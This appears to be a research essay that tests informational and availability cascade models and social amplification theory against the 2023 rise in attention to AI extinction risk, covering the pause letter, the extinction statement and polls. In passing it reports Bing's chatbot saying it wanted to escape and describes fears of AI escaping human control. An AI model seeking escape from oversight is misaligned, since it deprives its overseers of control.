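# The 2023 surge of attention to AI extinction risk as a test of cascade models

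## What happened between November 2022 and December 2023

Between the end of November 2022 and December 2023, the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction spread from a small specialist community to newspaper front pages, US Senate hearings and an international summit. Philosophers and some computer scientists had argued for years that machines more capable than people might escape human control. They called the danger an "existential risk", a term that covers extinction and any other permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In 2023 the claim reached a much larger audience, and several of the most eminent AI scientists began to make it in public.

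This change has four competing explanations. The first is a cascade, in which people copied each other's alarm and each new voice made the claim seem more credible while adding little evidence. The second is that journalists, campaigners and institutions amplified a handful of events because those events seemed to signal a new kind of danger. The third is that experts and the public separately revised their views based on evidence everyone could see, mainly the new AI systems. The fourth, which has little to do with belief, is that governments acted because a problem, ready proposals and a favourable political mood happened to coincide. The explanations imply different orders of events, so the dates matter.

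### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to an account of the launch that Willison (2023) quoted, employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days. By early February it had more than 100 million.

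OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had adapted ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The post listed ordinary faults, such as wordiness and wrong answers that sound plausible. Much of what the public encountered in November had therefore existed for most of the year, and the novelty was a free and easy way to try it. Anyone who argues that new evidence drove the alarm has to decide whether easier access counts as new evidence.

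In early February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. On 16 February, the New York Times published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, in which Roose (2023) described an exchange where the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine, and declared its love for him. The newspaper ran the story on its front page (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft attributed this behaviour to very long sessions, which could confuse the model. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early users, it capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 turns a day. It said only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Few users can have had an exchange like Roose's, so most people who knew about Sydney must have heard about it from someone else.

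OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported that it achieved top-level scores on standardised tests, including the bar exam, but still had some of the failings of earlier versions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, then published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month halt to their most advanced training. This "pause letter" is dated 22 March, but it became news on 29 March, when journalists including Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it. The institute had circulated the text under embargo. Someone shared it on social media too early, and people maliciously added false names before the institute was ready, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for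 a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Daily measures of attention must date the letter to 29 March, because using 22 March would attribute a week of interest in GPT-4 to the letter.

Also on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned of AI catastrophe for about two decades, argued in TIME that a six-month pause was far too short and that the companies should shut down such work indefinitely. He wrote, "There is no plan." His article and the first reports of the letter appeared on the same day, so researchers cannot separate their effects using daily counts of searches or articles.

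### From Hinton's departure to the EU agreement

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* discussed his resignation alongside GPT-4 and the pause letter, and attributed to him the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase also appears in the first sentence of the letter. Either Hinton was repeating the letter or the reporter mixed up his words with the letter's. In both cases, readers saw the letter's language again, now presented as the opinion of another authority. This is one reason why the number of people expressing alarm is a poor measure of how many reached that judgment independently.

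On 16 May a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how to regulate AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Senate subcommittee held another hearing on AI regulation on 25 July, with a panel that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

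Governments took their most significant actions in the autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In March, however, its government had ruled out a dedicated AI regulator, according to the BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* (2023). OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, and he returned as chief executive five days later. On 8 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on the terms of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

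### What the two texts ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of about 600 words, mainly asks all AI companies "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It asks for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies do not stop by themselves. The companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also asks policymakers for a longer list of measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It warns of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and loss of control over civilisation, but does not use the word "extinction".

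Bengio and Russell advised on the drafting. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute conceded that not all of them agreed with every part. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, highlighted five signatories: Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. About 1,100 people had signed when the letter was first reported on 29 March. Two days later the newsletter reported over 30,000 signatures, and the institute's page has since shown 31,810. If the newsletter's figure is right, nearly all the signatories signed within days.

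The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no deadline or measure and assigns the work to nobody, so a person could sign it and continue training larger models.

The signatories reflect this difference. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the leading AI companies, all signed the statement. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates had declined to sign the letter because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, but he signed the statement. Hinton signed it too, as did Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader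 from Meta had signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

In a short preamble to the statement, the center's staff wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else knows it. The organisers therefore thought that some experts had been keeping quiet, and they designed the list of names to change what experts believed about each other. A central dispute between the explanations is whether the list revealed opinions that people already held or gave them a reason to adopt new ones.

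### Attention, concern, belief and action

Descriptions of 2023 often run together four things that can rise independently.

Attention here means how much people search for, read and write about a subject. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, searched two publications for the word "ChatGPT" up to 20 May 2023 and found 71 articles in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail and 20 in The Economist. She kept the 55 that also contained education terms and sorted them by theme. Vulnerability, fear or existential risk came up in 19 of them, job losses in 18, and the scope of what the technology could do in 27. The first theme is broad and could include both a teacher's fear of cheating and a scientist's fear of extinction, and the search ended ten days before the extinction statement. Even so, given these counts, a rise in articles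 about AI should not be assumed to be a rise in attention to extinction.

Stated concern is what people tell pollsters. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and presented the figure as a sign of "growing public sentiment". A single poll measures concern at one time, so it cannot show growth. Respondents who agree that AI is a threat also have not said how likely they think the worst outcome is.

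Belief here means the probability a person gives to human extinction from AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite two results from 2023 that show how much belief and concern can differ. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. In a survey of AI researchers the same year, the median probability of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

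Kestin and Soares also put both questions to the same people, 89 attendees of a talk about AI extinction at Harvard in March 2026. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, while only 57% put its probability at 40% or more. So at least a third of the audience agreed with the statement but thought the outcome less likely than 40%. These views are consistent. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, observe that most experts who warn of extinction do not think it probable, but think the stakes are too high to ignore a small or unknown chance.

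Government action can also change independently of public fear. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, repeated the wording of the extinction statement to the United Nations General Assembly. Yet Druzin and colleagues argue that neither the American executive order, which the Trump administration later revoked, nor the EU's AI Act directly confronts the risk of extinction. On their reading, governments did a good deal about AI in 2023 but rather little about that risk. Counting new rules would therefore be a poor way to measure public fear in a test of cascade models.

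### The availability heuristic

Cascade models of public alarm start from the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Suppose burglars break into a house. For the next few weeks, the neighbours check their locks twice and think a burglary in their street is much more likely than they did a month earlier, although one break-in hardly changes the town's crime rate. The shortcut often works, since common events are usually easy to recall. It misleads when an example is easy to recall because it was vivid, recent or repeatedly mentioned.

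Extinction is an odd case for the availability heuristic, because nobody can remember an instance. In 2023 people could recall only substitutes, such as a scene from a film, Roose's conversation with Bing or a famous scientist's warning. If the heuristic was at work, estimates of the risk should have risen after such events, even those that carried little information, and then fallen as the memory faded. But the heuristic describes only individual judgment. To explain how a whole society reacted, a theory must also explain who supplied the examples and why they kept coming.

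### Testing a model on one episode

No published study appears to have tested these explanations directly against each other using the events of 2023. The evidence is scattered across polls, repeated surveys of the same people, article counts and the public record, and most of the researchers who gathered it were studying other questions.

One episode can count against a model. If a model implies that concern will collapse after the first setback, and concern holds steady, the model has failed in that case. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because several models may imply the same outcome. All four explanations imply more articles about AI risk in the spring of 2023, so the increase favours none of them. Only predictions on which they disagree can help distinguish between them.

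The effect of any single event is also hard to isolate, because nobody can rerun 2023 without the pause letter and the events were not independent. The letter's signatories named GPT-4 in their request, and Hinton spoke after both GPT-4's release and the letter. People study 2023 because attention surged then, whereas warnings that nobody took up leave little to study. Researchers cannot tell from one surge how often cascades happen, or why some warnings catch on and others do not.

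Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience immediately before and after a session of about an hour, so little besides the session could have changed anyone's mind. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Soares, who gave the talk, heads an institute that campaigns against building such systems, and he and Kestin acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher numbers. The results don't distinguish people who were persuaded by the arguments from people who conformed to those around them, so they leave open whether evidence or a cascade explains the change.

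A single year does, however, contain many smaller observations, spread over different days, countries and groups of people. The explanations part on six questions that such observations can help to settle:

1. What triggered attention? If people were responding to the technology, interest should jump when companies release models. If they were responding to one another, it should jump when famous people sign letters.
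2. Where did the public get its beliefs, from using ChatGPT or from the news?
3. How long did concern last? A cascade rests on little evidence and should fade or reverse easily. Government action that began in a political opening could carry on after the public had lost interest.
4. How did concern take a shock? The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 is the nearest thing to a trial.
5. Did opinion converge? Copying should draw people towards one view, at least among those who listen to the same voices. The critics were there from the start, though: the computer scientist Andrew Ng called the pause "a terrible idea" on the day the letter became news.
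6. Was the shift justified? How a belief spread does not settle whether it is true, and people who copy a well-informed neighbour may end up closer to the truth than people who work alone.

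## The view that people followed other people's alarm

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives an exact economic model of how a crowd can become confident on very little evidence. It aims to explain why people in the same place so often behave alike, and why their shared behaviour can suddenly change. In one example, a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper leans towards rejecting it too. If the second journal also rejects it, a third referee has even more reason to do the same, although the second may have added hardly any judgment of their own. On this view of 2023, people counted each new warning about AI as further evidence, when many of those giving the warnings had relied on earlier ones.

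### How an informational cascade works

In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something or reject it. The world is in one of two states, equally likely at the start, and adopting is right in one while rejecting is right in the other. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the true state with probability p, which is more than one half. Errors in the signals are independent of one another. Everyone can see what the people ahead of them chose, but not their signals. They all want only to be right, and nobody gains anything by conforming.

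For 2023, let the two states be that AI poses a serious risk of extinction and that it does not, and let adopting mean endorsing the claim in public. A person's signal is what they make of the evidence alone, either alarming or reassuring. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, so p = 0.7. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research that followed.

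Ann has only her own signal, so she endorses the claim if it is alarming and rejects it otherwise. Anyone watching can work out her signal from her choice. Suppose she endorses. If Bob's signal is also alarming, he endorses too. If it is reassuring, it cancels Ann's and leaves him at 50%, so he tosses a coin.

Suppose Bob also endorses. Carol doesn't know whether he saw an alarming signal or tossed a coin, so she has to allow for both. The chance of two endorsements is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if the risk is real, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if it is not. The two states were equally likely at the start, so the probability that the risk is real, given only the two public endorsements, is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753.

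If Carol receives a reassuring signal, which has probability 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.7 if it is not, her estimate falls to (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.567. This is still above one half, so she endorses the claim against her own evidence. She would also have endorsed it after an alarming signal, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. The fourth and fifth people therefore face the same decision as Carol and also endorse the claim. An informational cascade has begun, because each person's best choice no longer depends on their private signal. The public estimate stays at 0.753 even after 30,000 people have endorsed the claim.

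Cascades are often wrong. After Ann and Bob choose, the chance of a cascade on the right answer is 59.5% and on the wrong answer 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases, Ann and Bob have disagreed, so their choices cancel and Carol is in the same position Ann was. About 25% of cascades (0.195 / 0.79) are therefore wrong, whether they form after the first two choices or later. They also form quickly, and the chance that ten people choose without starting one is only about 0.04% (0.21 to the fifth power).

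With p = 0.7, someone who relied on their own signal alone would be right 70% of the time, and someone in a cascade is right 75.3% of the time. If people could see one another's signals, those late in the line would be almost certain to be right, so a cascade delivers less than a fifth of the possible improvement. The people in the model reason correctly, but most of their evidence goes unused because their choices stop revealing it.

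### Why a cascade is fragile

Suppose somebody publishes one reassuring signal after thousands of endorsements, and it is no more accurate than anyone else's. The public estimate drops from 0.753 to 0.567. If the next person's own signal is also reassuring, her estimate falls to 0.359, and she rejects the claim.

| What the next person knows | Probability that the risk is real | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
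| Two or more endorsements | 0.753 | Endorse |
| The endorsements and her own reassuring signal | 0.567 | Endorse |
| The endorsements, one published reassuring signal and her own reassuring signal | 0.359 | Reject |

If her own signal had been alarming, she would have endorsed the claim. Her choice again depends on her own signal, so the cascade has broken. Economists call cascades fragile because publishing one ordinary person's evidence may be enough to undo everyone's agreement. This can happen because people stop using their own evidence as soon as the public evidence slightly outweighs it, so the public evidence never gets much stronger than that.

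Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when a group punishes dissenters, conformity becomes sturdier the longer it lasts, and small shocks don't disturb it. Fragility is therefore a useful sign that agreement comes from an informational cascade rather than from punishment.

A fragile cascade can still last a long time. In the basic model, it continues forever unless new evidence arrives or people suspect that the facts have changed. In the worked example, people would start using their own signals again once they thought there was more than about a 21% chance that the true state had been redrawn. AI companies release new systems every few months, so people often have reason to suspect that the facts have changed.

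A crowd can be less accurate when its first member is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose Ann decides first, and everyone knows that her signals are right 71% of the time and other people's 70%. Bob follows Ann even when his own signal is reassuring, because hers is slightly better, and so does everybody after him. The whole crowd then relies on Ann's evidence and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75.3% if everyone were equally informed. The survey calls people like Ann "fashion leaders" and mentions an old remedy. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges committed themselves before they heard from the most respected ones.

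### Adding reputation

Unlike Ann, Bob and Carol, who care only about being right, most people also care how they look. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein included this motive in their theory of public scares about health and the environment, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In a reputational cascade, people voice a view to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for taking a public position that differs from one's private one.

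Kuran and Sunstein illustrate both motives with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where buried chemical waste caused a national scare in the late 1970s. Two residents say the site is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud, because he doesn't want to seem stupid or callous. A fourth takes all three opinions as evidence, not knowing that the third resident is pretending, and becomes sincerely alarmed. They call the combined process an availability cascade. It usually starts with a striking event, and it speeds up because people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. Meanwhile, doubters hear fewer and fewer people share their doubts, and some stop doubting.

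People can respond to public pressure before it arises. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern, in case the public later decides that it was serious. Kuran and Sunstein call this "reputational insurance". The same incentive could apply to a politician or executive deciding whether to sign a statement about AI, since signing has little downside and may look wise later.

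Some people try to start cascades on purpose. These "availability entrepreneurs" draw attention to particular events, supply journalists with material and suggest how to interpret it. In one common pattern, a campaign group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies, and press coverage of the hearings increases public demand for action. Kuran and Sunstein think many of these people, perhaps most, believe their own warnings, partly because they spend their time with others who believe them. They also allow that the result can be good. If global warming is serious but anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic, people who privately agree will keep quiet, and a campaign can free them to speak.

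The theory requires that most people have little reliable information of their own. They must also differ in how readily they respond to others, so that some move early and some late. Kuran and Sunstein remark that if everyone were alike, they would all shift at once and independently. A reputational cascade also requires enough people who are willing to adjust what they say to suit others. When people trust different sources, several local cascades may form within separate groups and leave outsiders unmoved.

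A consensus can also form around a view that many people endorse but few hold strongly. Such a consensus puts only modest pressure on dissenters, and an observer can infer less from it about what people privately think. A long list of signatures under a mild sentence could easily reflect this kind of consensus.

### The case that 2023 was a cascade

The first precondition held in 2023 about as well as it ever does, because hardly anyone could assess for themselves whether future AI systems might wipe out humanity. People who used ChatGPT saw that it wrote fluently and made mistakes, but they could infer very little from that about machines that did not yet exist. Specialists often didn't know either. Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who knew GPT-4 well, whether the model had developed goals of its own, and Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." People in this position have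 good reason to look at what better-informed people do.

People saw a series of famous names, beginning with the pause letter at the end of March and continuing with Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement in May. The statement's organisers also began with the people others were most likely to follow. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. The Sanhedrin used the opposite order, with junior judges voting first so that senior judges would not sway them. An employee who knew that Hinton and the company's chief executive had signed had reason to sign too, because these people probably knew something and signing was now plainly safe.

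The center's press release relied mostly on the signatories' standing. It said they included the two most cited computer scientists, authors of the standard textbooks and three winners of the Turing Award. It did not explain how an AI system would cause extinction. A reader without technical knowledge learned that eminent people were worried but very little about why, which is close to Carol's position.

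The statement was also easy to repeat. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message". The statement was one sentence, so a newspaper could print it in full and Oliver Dowden could repeat it at the United Nations. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made statements seem truer. But the statement cannot have started the process. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day as the statement, already called 2023 the year the risk "went mainstream" and noted that the British prime minister's office had invoked the risk.

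Some of the best evidence that reputation mattered came from the campaigners. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Semafor that before the pause letter people were "afraid of articulating" their anxiety because others might brand them "Luddite scaremongers". David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to push for the extinction statement, told the Associated Press (O’Brien 2023, *Experts*) that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. Hendrycks said the organisers had to get researchers "to sort of come out of the closet". *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed hope that the statement would move the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without losing respect. By Kuran and Sunstein's definition, these campaigners were openly acting as availability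 entrepreneurs.

But the campaigners' accounts describe preference falsification in the opposite direction from Love Canal. Researchers had been hiding concern, and the campaign made it safer to admit. If that is right, part of the surge was people finally saying what they already thought. The campaigners had an interest in this account, since it implies that experts had agreed with them all along. A sceptic can reply that by June the pressure had reversed and some people were exaggerating their concern. Both could be true of different people. Anonymous surveys from before 2023 are one way to check whether AI researchers were already concerned, because respondents had little reason to hide their views.

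Critics at the time were certain that people were following other people's alarm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose such risks. "Ghost stories are contagious," she added, in remarks that The Living Library reproduced from MIT Technology Review. Her second remark expresses the informational half of the theory, but it depends on the first. If the evidence had not changed since 1950, something else must explain why so many people became alarmed at once, but if it had, they may have become alarmed because they noticed the change.

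UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) described a formula for producing alarm, which was to find the inventor of a new AI technology and get them to call it dangerous, preferably in an open letter alongside other "distinguished experts". Its subtitle asked why technology billionaires were "pretending to be scared", which amounts to accusing them of preference falsification. The motive is hard to establish. Kuran and Sunstein observe that people distrust a chemical manufacturer who says that chemicals are safe. By the same logic, executives who call their own product dangerous should be unusually believable, unless the warning also works as advertising. O'Brien reported that critics saw the warnings as advertising that exaggerated what the products could do.

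Others concentrated on the organisers and their money. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traced hundreds of organisations concerned with AI extinction to three wealthy donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* objected that the pause letter offered rhetorical questions and no evidence that large language models pose an unprecedented threat to human existence. A theory of the 2023 surge has to explain why this attempt succeeded when years of earlier warnings had reached so few people, and funding explains only how campaigners could keep trying.

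The investor Marc Andreessen has done much to popularise Kuran and Sunstein's idea. In his essay *Availability Cascades*, he called their paper the most important he had encountered in 20 years. The essay never mentions AI, however, and its examples are news organisations, politicians, activists and start-up founders. Andreessen also writes that the existence or size of a cascade gives no information about whether its subject is important, which is a reason not to use the theory to dismiss a fear.

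A later episode shows how much availability can matter without new evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post, and an online panic followed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the panic began when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Such estimates had been public for years. If they were news to so many people, the warnings of 2023 had either never reached them or been mostly forgotten.

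### What the signatures concealed

One objection is that people saw signatories' reasons as well as their names. In the model, Carol knows what Ann and Bob chose but not why. In 2023, signatories gave interviews and wrote articles, and the pause letter contained some argument. If reasons carry evidence, the public was partly in the other situation that economists study, where everyone can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. In that situation, evidence keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right answer, even if the majority was wrong at first.

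The reasons people signed the pause letter are unusually well documented. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mainly early signatories, for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Those who replied may differ from those who did not, and the sample excludes everyone who refused to sign, so the results can show what signing meant to some people but not how common each view was.

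These signatories had their own reasons for signing. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that companies were practising "bad engineering" by releasing systems they did not understand. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision, feared an arms race in AI weapons. Others worried about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. James Koppel, whose main worry was extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build such systems. These people do not seem to have set aside their own judgment because others had signed. The Future of Life Institute had also collected hundreds of expert signatures weeks before publication, so the earliest signatories could not have been following the public reaction.

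The same interviews also show how misleading a signature could be. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes in the letter, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he saw that the letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories".

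Baeza-Yates signed because the other names convinced him that people would pay attention to the letter. They did not convince him that it was right, and he does not seem to have signed to please anyone, so his motive fits neither kind of cascade. A list can grow in this way without anyone learning anything about the risk or feeling pressure to conform.

Readers had no easy way of knowing this. Carol can draw a sound conclusion from Bob's choice because she knows exactly what would lead him to make it. A newspaper reader who saw 1,100 names under a warning about losing control of civilisation would naturally assume that all of them feared that outcome, when many had signed out of concern about misinformation or careless engineering. Readers could misinterpret signatures on the extinction statement in the same way. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, and anyone who had not read his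 blog could take his name as evidence of alarm. On 1 June, two days after the statement appeared, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he expected to see new security risks "coming long before they get here", and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Open letters also differ from the model because they list only the people who agreed to sign, while Carol sees refusals too. Readers of a letter cannot tell whether the organisers approached 1,200 people or 20,000. Careful readers would therefore treat the list as weak evidence. Readers who did not allow for the missing refusals would become more confident than Carol ever is, so the real process could produce stronger mistaken beliefs than the model does.

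Signing is also a crude way to express an opinion. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades arise when people must choose from a few options, such as yes or no. When people can adjust their choices by small amounts, those choices usually still reflect their private evidence, and a cascade does not form. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% reveals more than one who signs a sentence, because different evidence would have led to a different number. The statement's brevity helped it attract people who disagreed about the details, but it also hid those details.

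The objection seriously weakens the cascade view as an explanation of AI researchers' behaviour, because they could read and judge one another's arguments. It weakens the view less for the general public, because a published reason adds to the evidence only if readers can tell whether it is a good one. Some reasons also contained no evidence about AI. The environmental writer Bill McKibben told O'Brien that he signed because the world had failed to heed early warnings about climate change. That is an argument for taking warnings seriously, but it relies on somebody else having had good grounds for this one. So the cascade view is most plausible as an account of how alarm spread from a few hundred experts to journalists, politicians and the public, and has much less support as an account of where the experts' own alarm came from.

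### What the view predicts

If people were following other people's alarm, a new AI model should draw little attention to extinction until somebody prominent calls it frightening. Once an informational cascade starts, more signatures should change few minds, because they add no new evidence. In an availability cascade, by contrast, each repetition makes the claim easier to recall, so the extinction statement could still have raised concern two months after the pause letter.

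If this view is right, the public learned its fear from the news and from acquaintances. Among people who follow the same news, those who have used ChatGPT should be no more afraid of extinction than those who haven't. Users might even be harder to sway, since they have some evidence of their own, however poor.

The informational model allows a cascade to continue indefinitely if nothing disturbs it, so steady concern alone would not refute it. The availability heuristic predicts that concern will fade. If concern held steady through a long period in which coverage of extinction fell and new evidence kept arriving, that would count against both versions.

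On this view, concern should rise or fall quickly after a shock such as the crisis at OpenAI, and by more than the news itself would justify. It should change most among people who know least about AI. The direction depends on what people took the event to mean, so it can be predicted clearly only when the event clearly discredited or clearly confirmed the alarm. People who voiced concern mainly to win approval should go quiet once doing so is no longer respectable, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

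Each group can have its own local cascade, so the theory fits both a single consensus and two hostile camps. That makes it hard to refute by looking at society as a whole, but it also predicts that within each group disagreement should shrink and dissenters should fall silent. This did not happen among AI scientists. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the fear of extinction "preposterously ridiculous" soon after the statement appeared. *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for scientists who had signed but described their fears as baffling. However, Kuran and Sunstein expect people with a lot of private information to hold out like this, so people without it provide a better test.

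The model implies that the size of the crowd is almost no evidence that the shift was justified. With p = 0.7, people in a cascade are right about three times in four, slightly more often than they would be alone, and the thirty-thousandth signature adds no evidence beyond the second. Someone who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction would have to find out what the first few people knew.

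## The view that events were amplified because of what they signalled

Cascade models trace how one person's choice affects the next person's, but they explain little about why some news alarms people and other news does not. Researchers who study risk began with that puzzle, having noticed that the public often reacts strongly to accidents that kill nobody and hardly at all to dangers that kill thousands. Their explanation is that people treat an event as a sign of what may come, and that journalists, campaigners, officials and friends strengthen or weaken that signal as they pass it on. On this view, GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google caused alarm in 2023 because they suggested a new danger that nobody fully understood or controlled.

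*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gave this explanation its standard form, the social amplification framework. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so they treat a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as equal if the expected damage is the same. Other people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how bad it could get. Extinction from AI would worry people on all these counts, whatever its probability.

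### An accident with few direct casualties

The framework's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the escaped radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the use of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

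They called these wider consequences ripple effects because they spread from the event to people and firms that had no part in it. Some ripples can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest phases of operation. Other ripples are economic. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

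Society can also play a risk down, which the framework calls attenuation. In the 1980s the public showed little interest in indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, all well-documented causes of death.

### The two stages of amplification

In the first stage, information about the risk passes through a series of "amplification stations", the people or organisations that receive it, interpret it and pass on a changed version. Examples are the scientist who assesses the risk, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends.

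The changes can begin with the experts. In 1984, when the public was very anxious about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency studied a pesticide called EDB. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that people also breathed in significant amounts from leaded petrol. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about cancer from food and water, but nothing about the air. The Center for AI Safety made a similar selection in 2023 when it included only the danger of extinction in its statement.

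Four attributes of the information affect how far it raises concern:

- **Volume.** Repeated stories direct attention to one risk and revive older fears, whether or not the stories are accurate. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people begin to doubt that anybody understands the hazard.
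- **Dramatization.** During the Three Mile Island accident, the media reported that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. In 2023 Roose's account of a chatbot that wanted to escape was dramatic in much the same way.
- **Symbolism.** Words carry associations of their own, as "mushroom cloud" does for nuclear energy. The extinction statement borrowed such associations by placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

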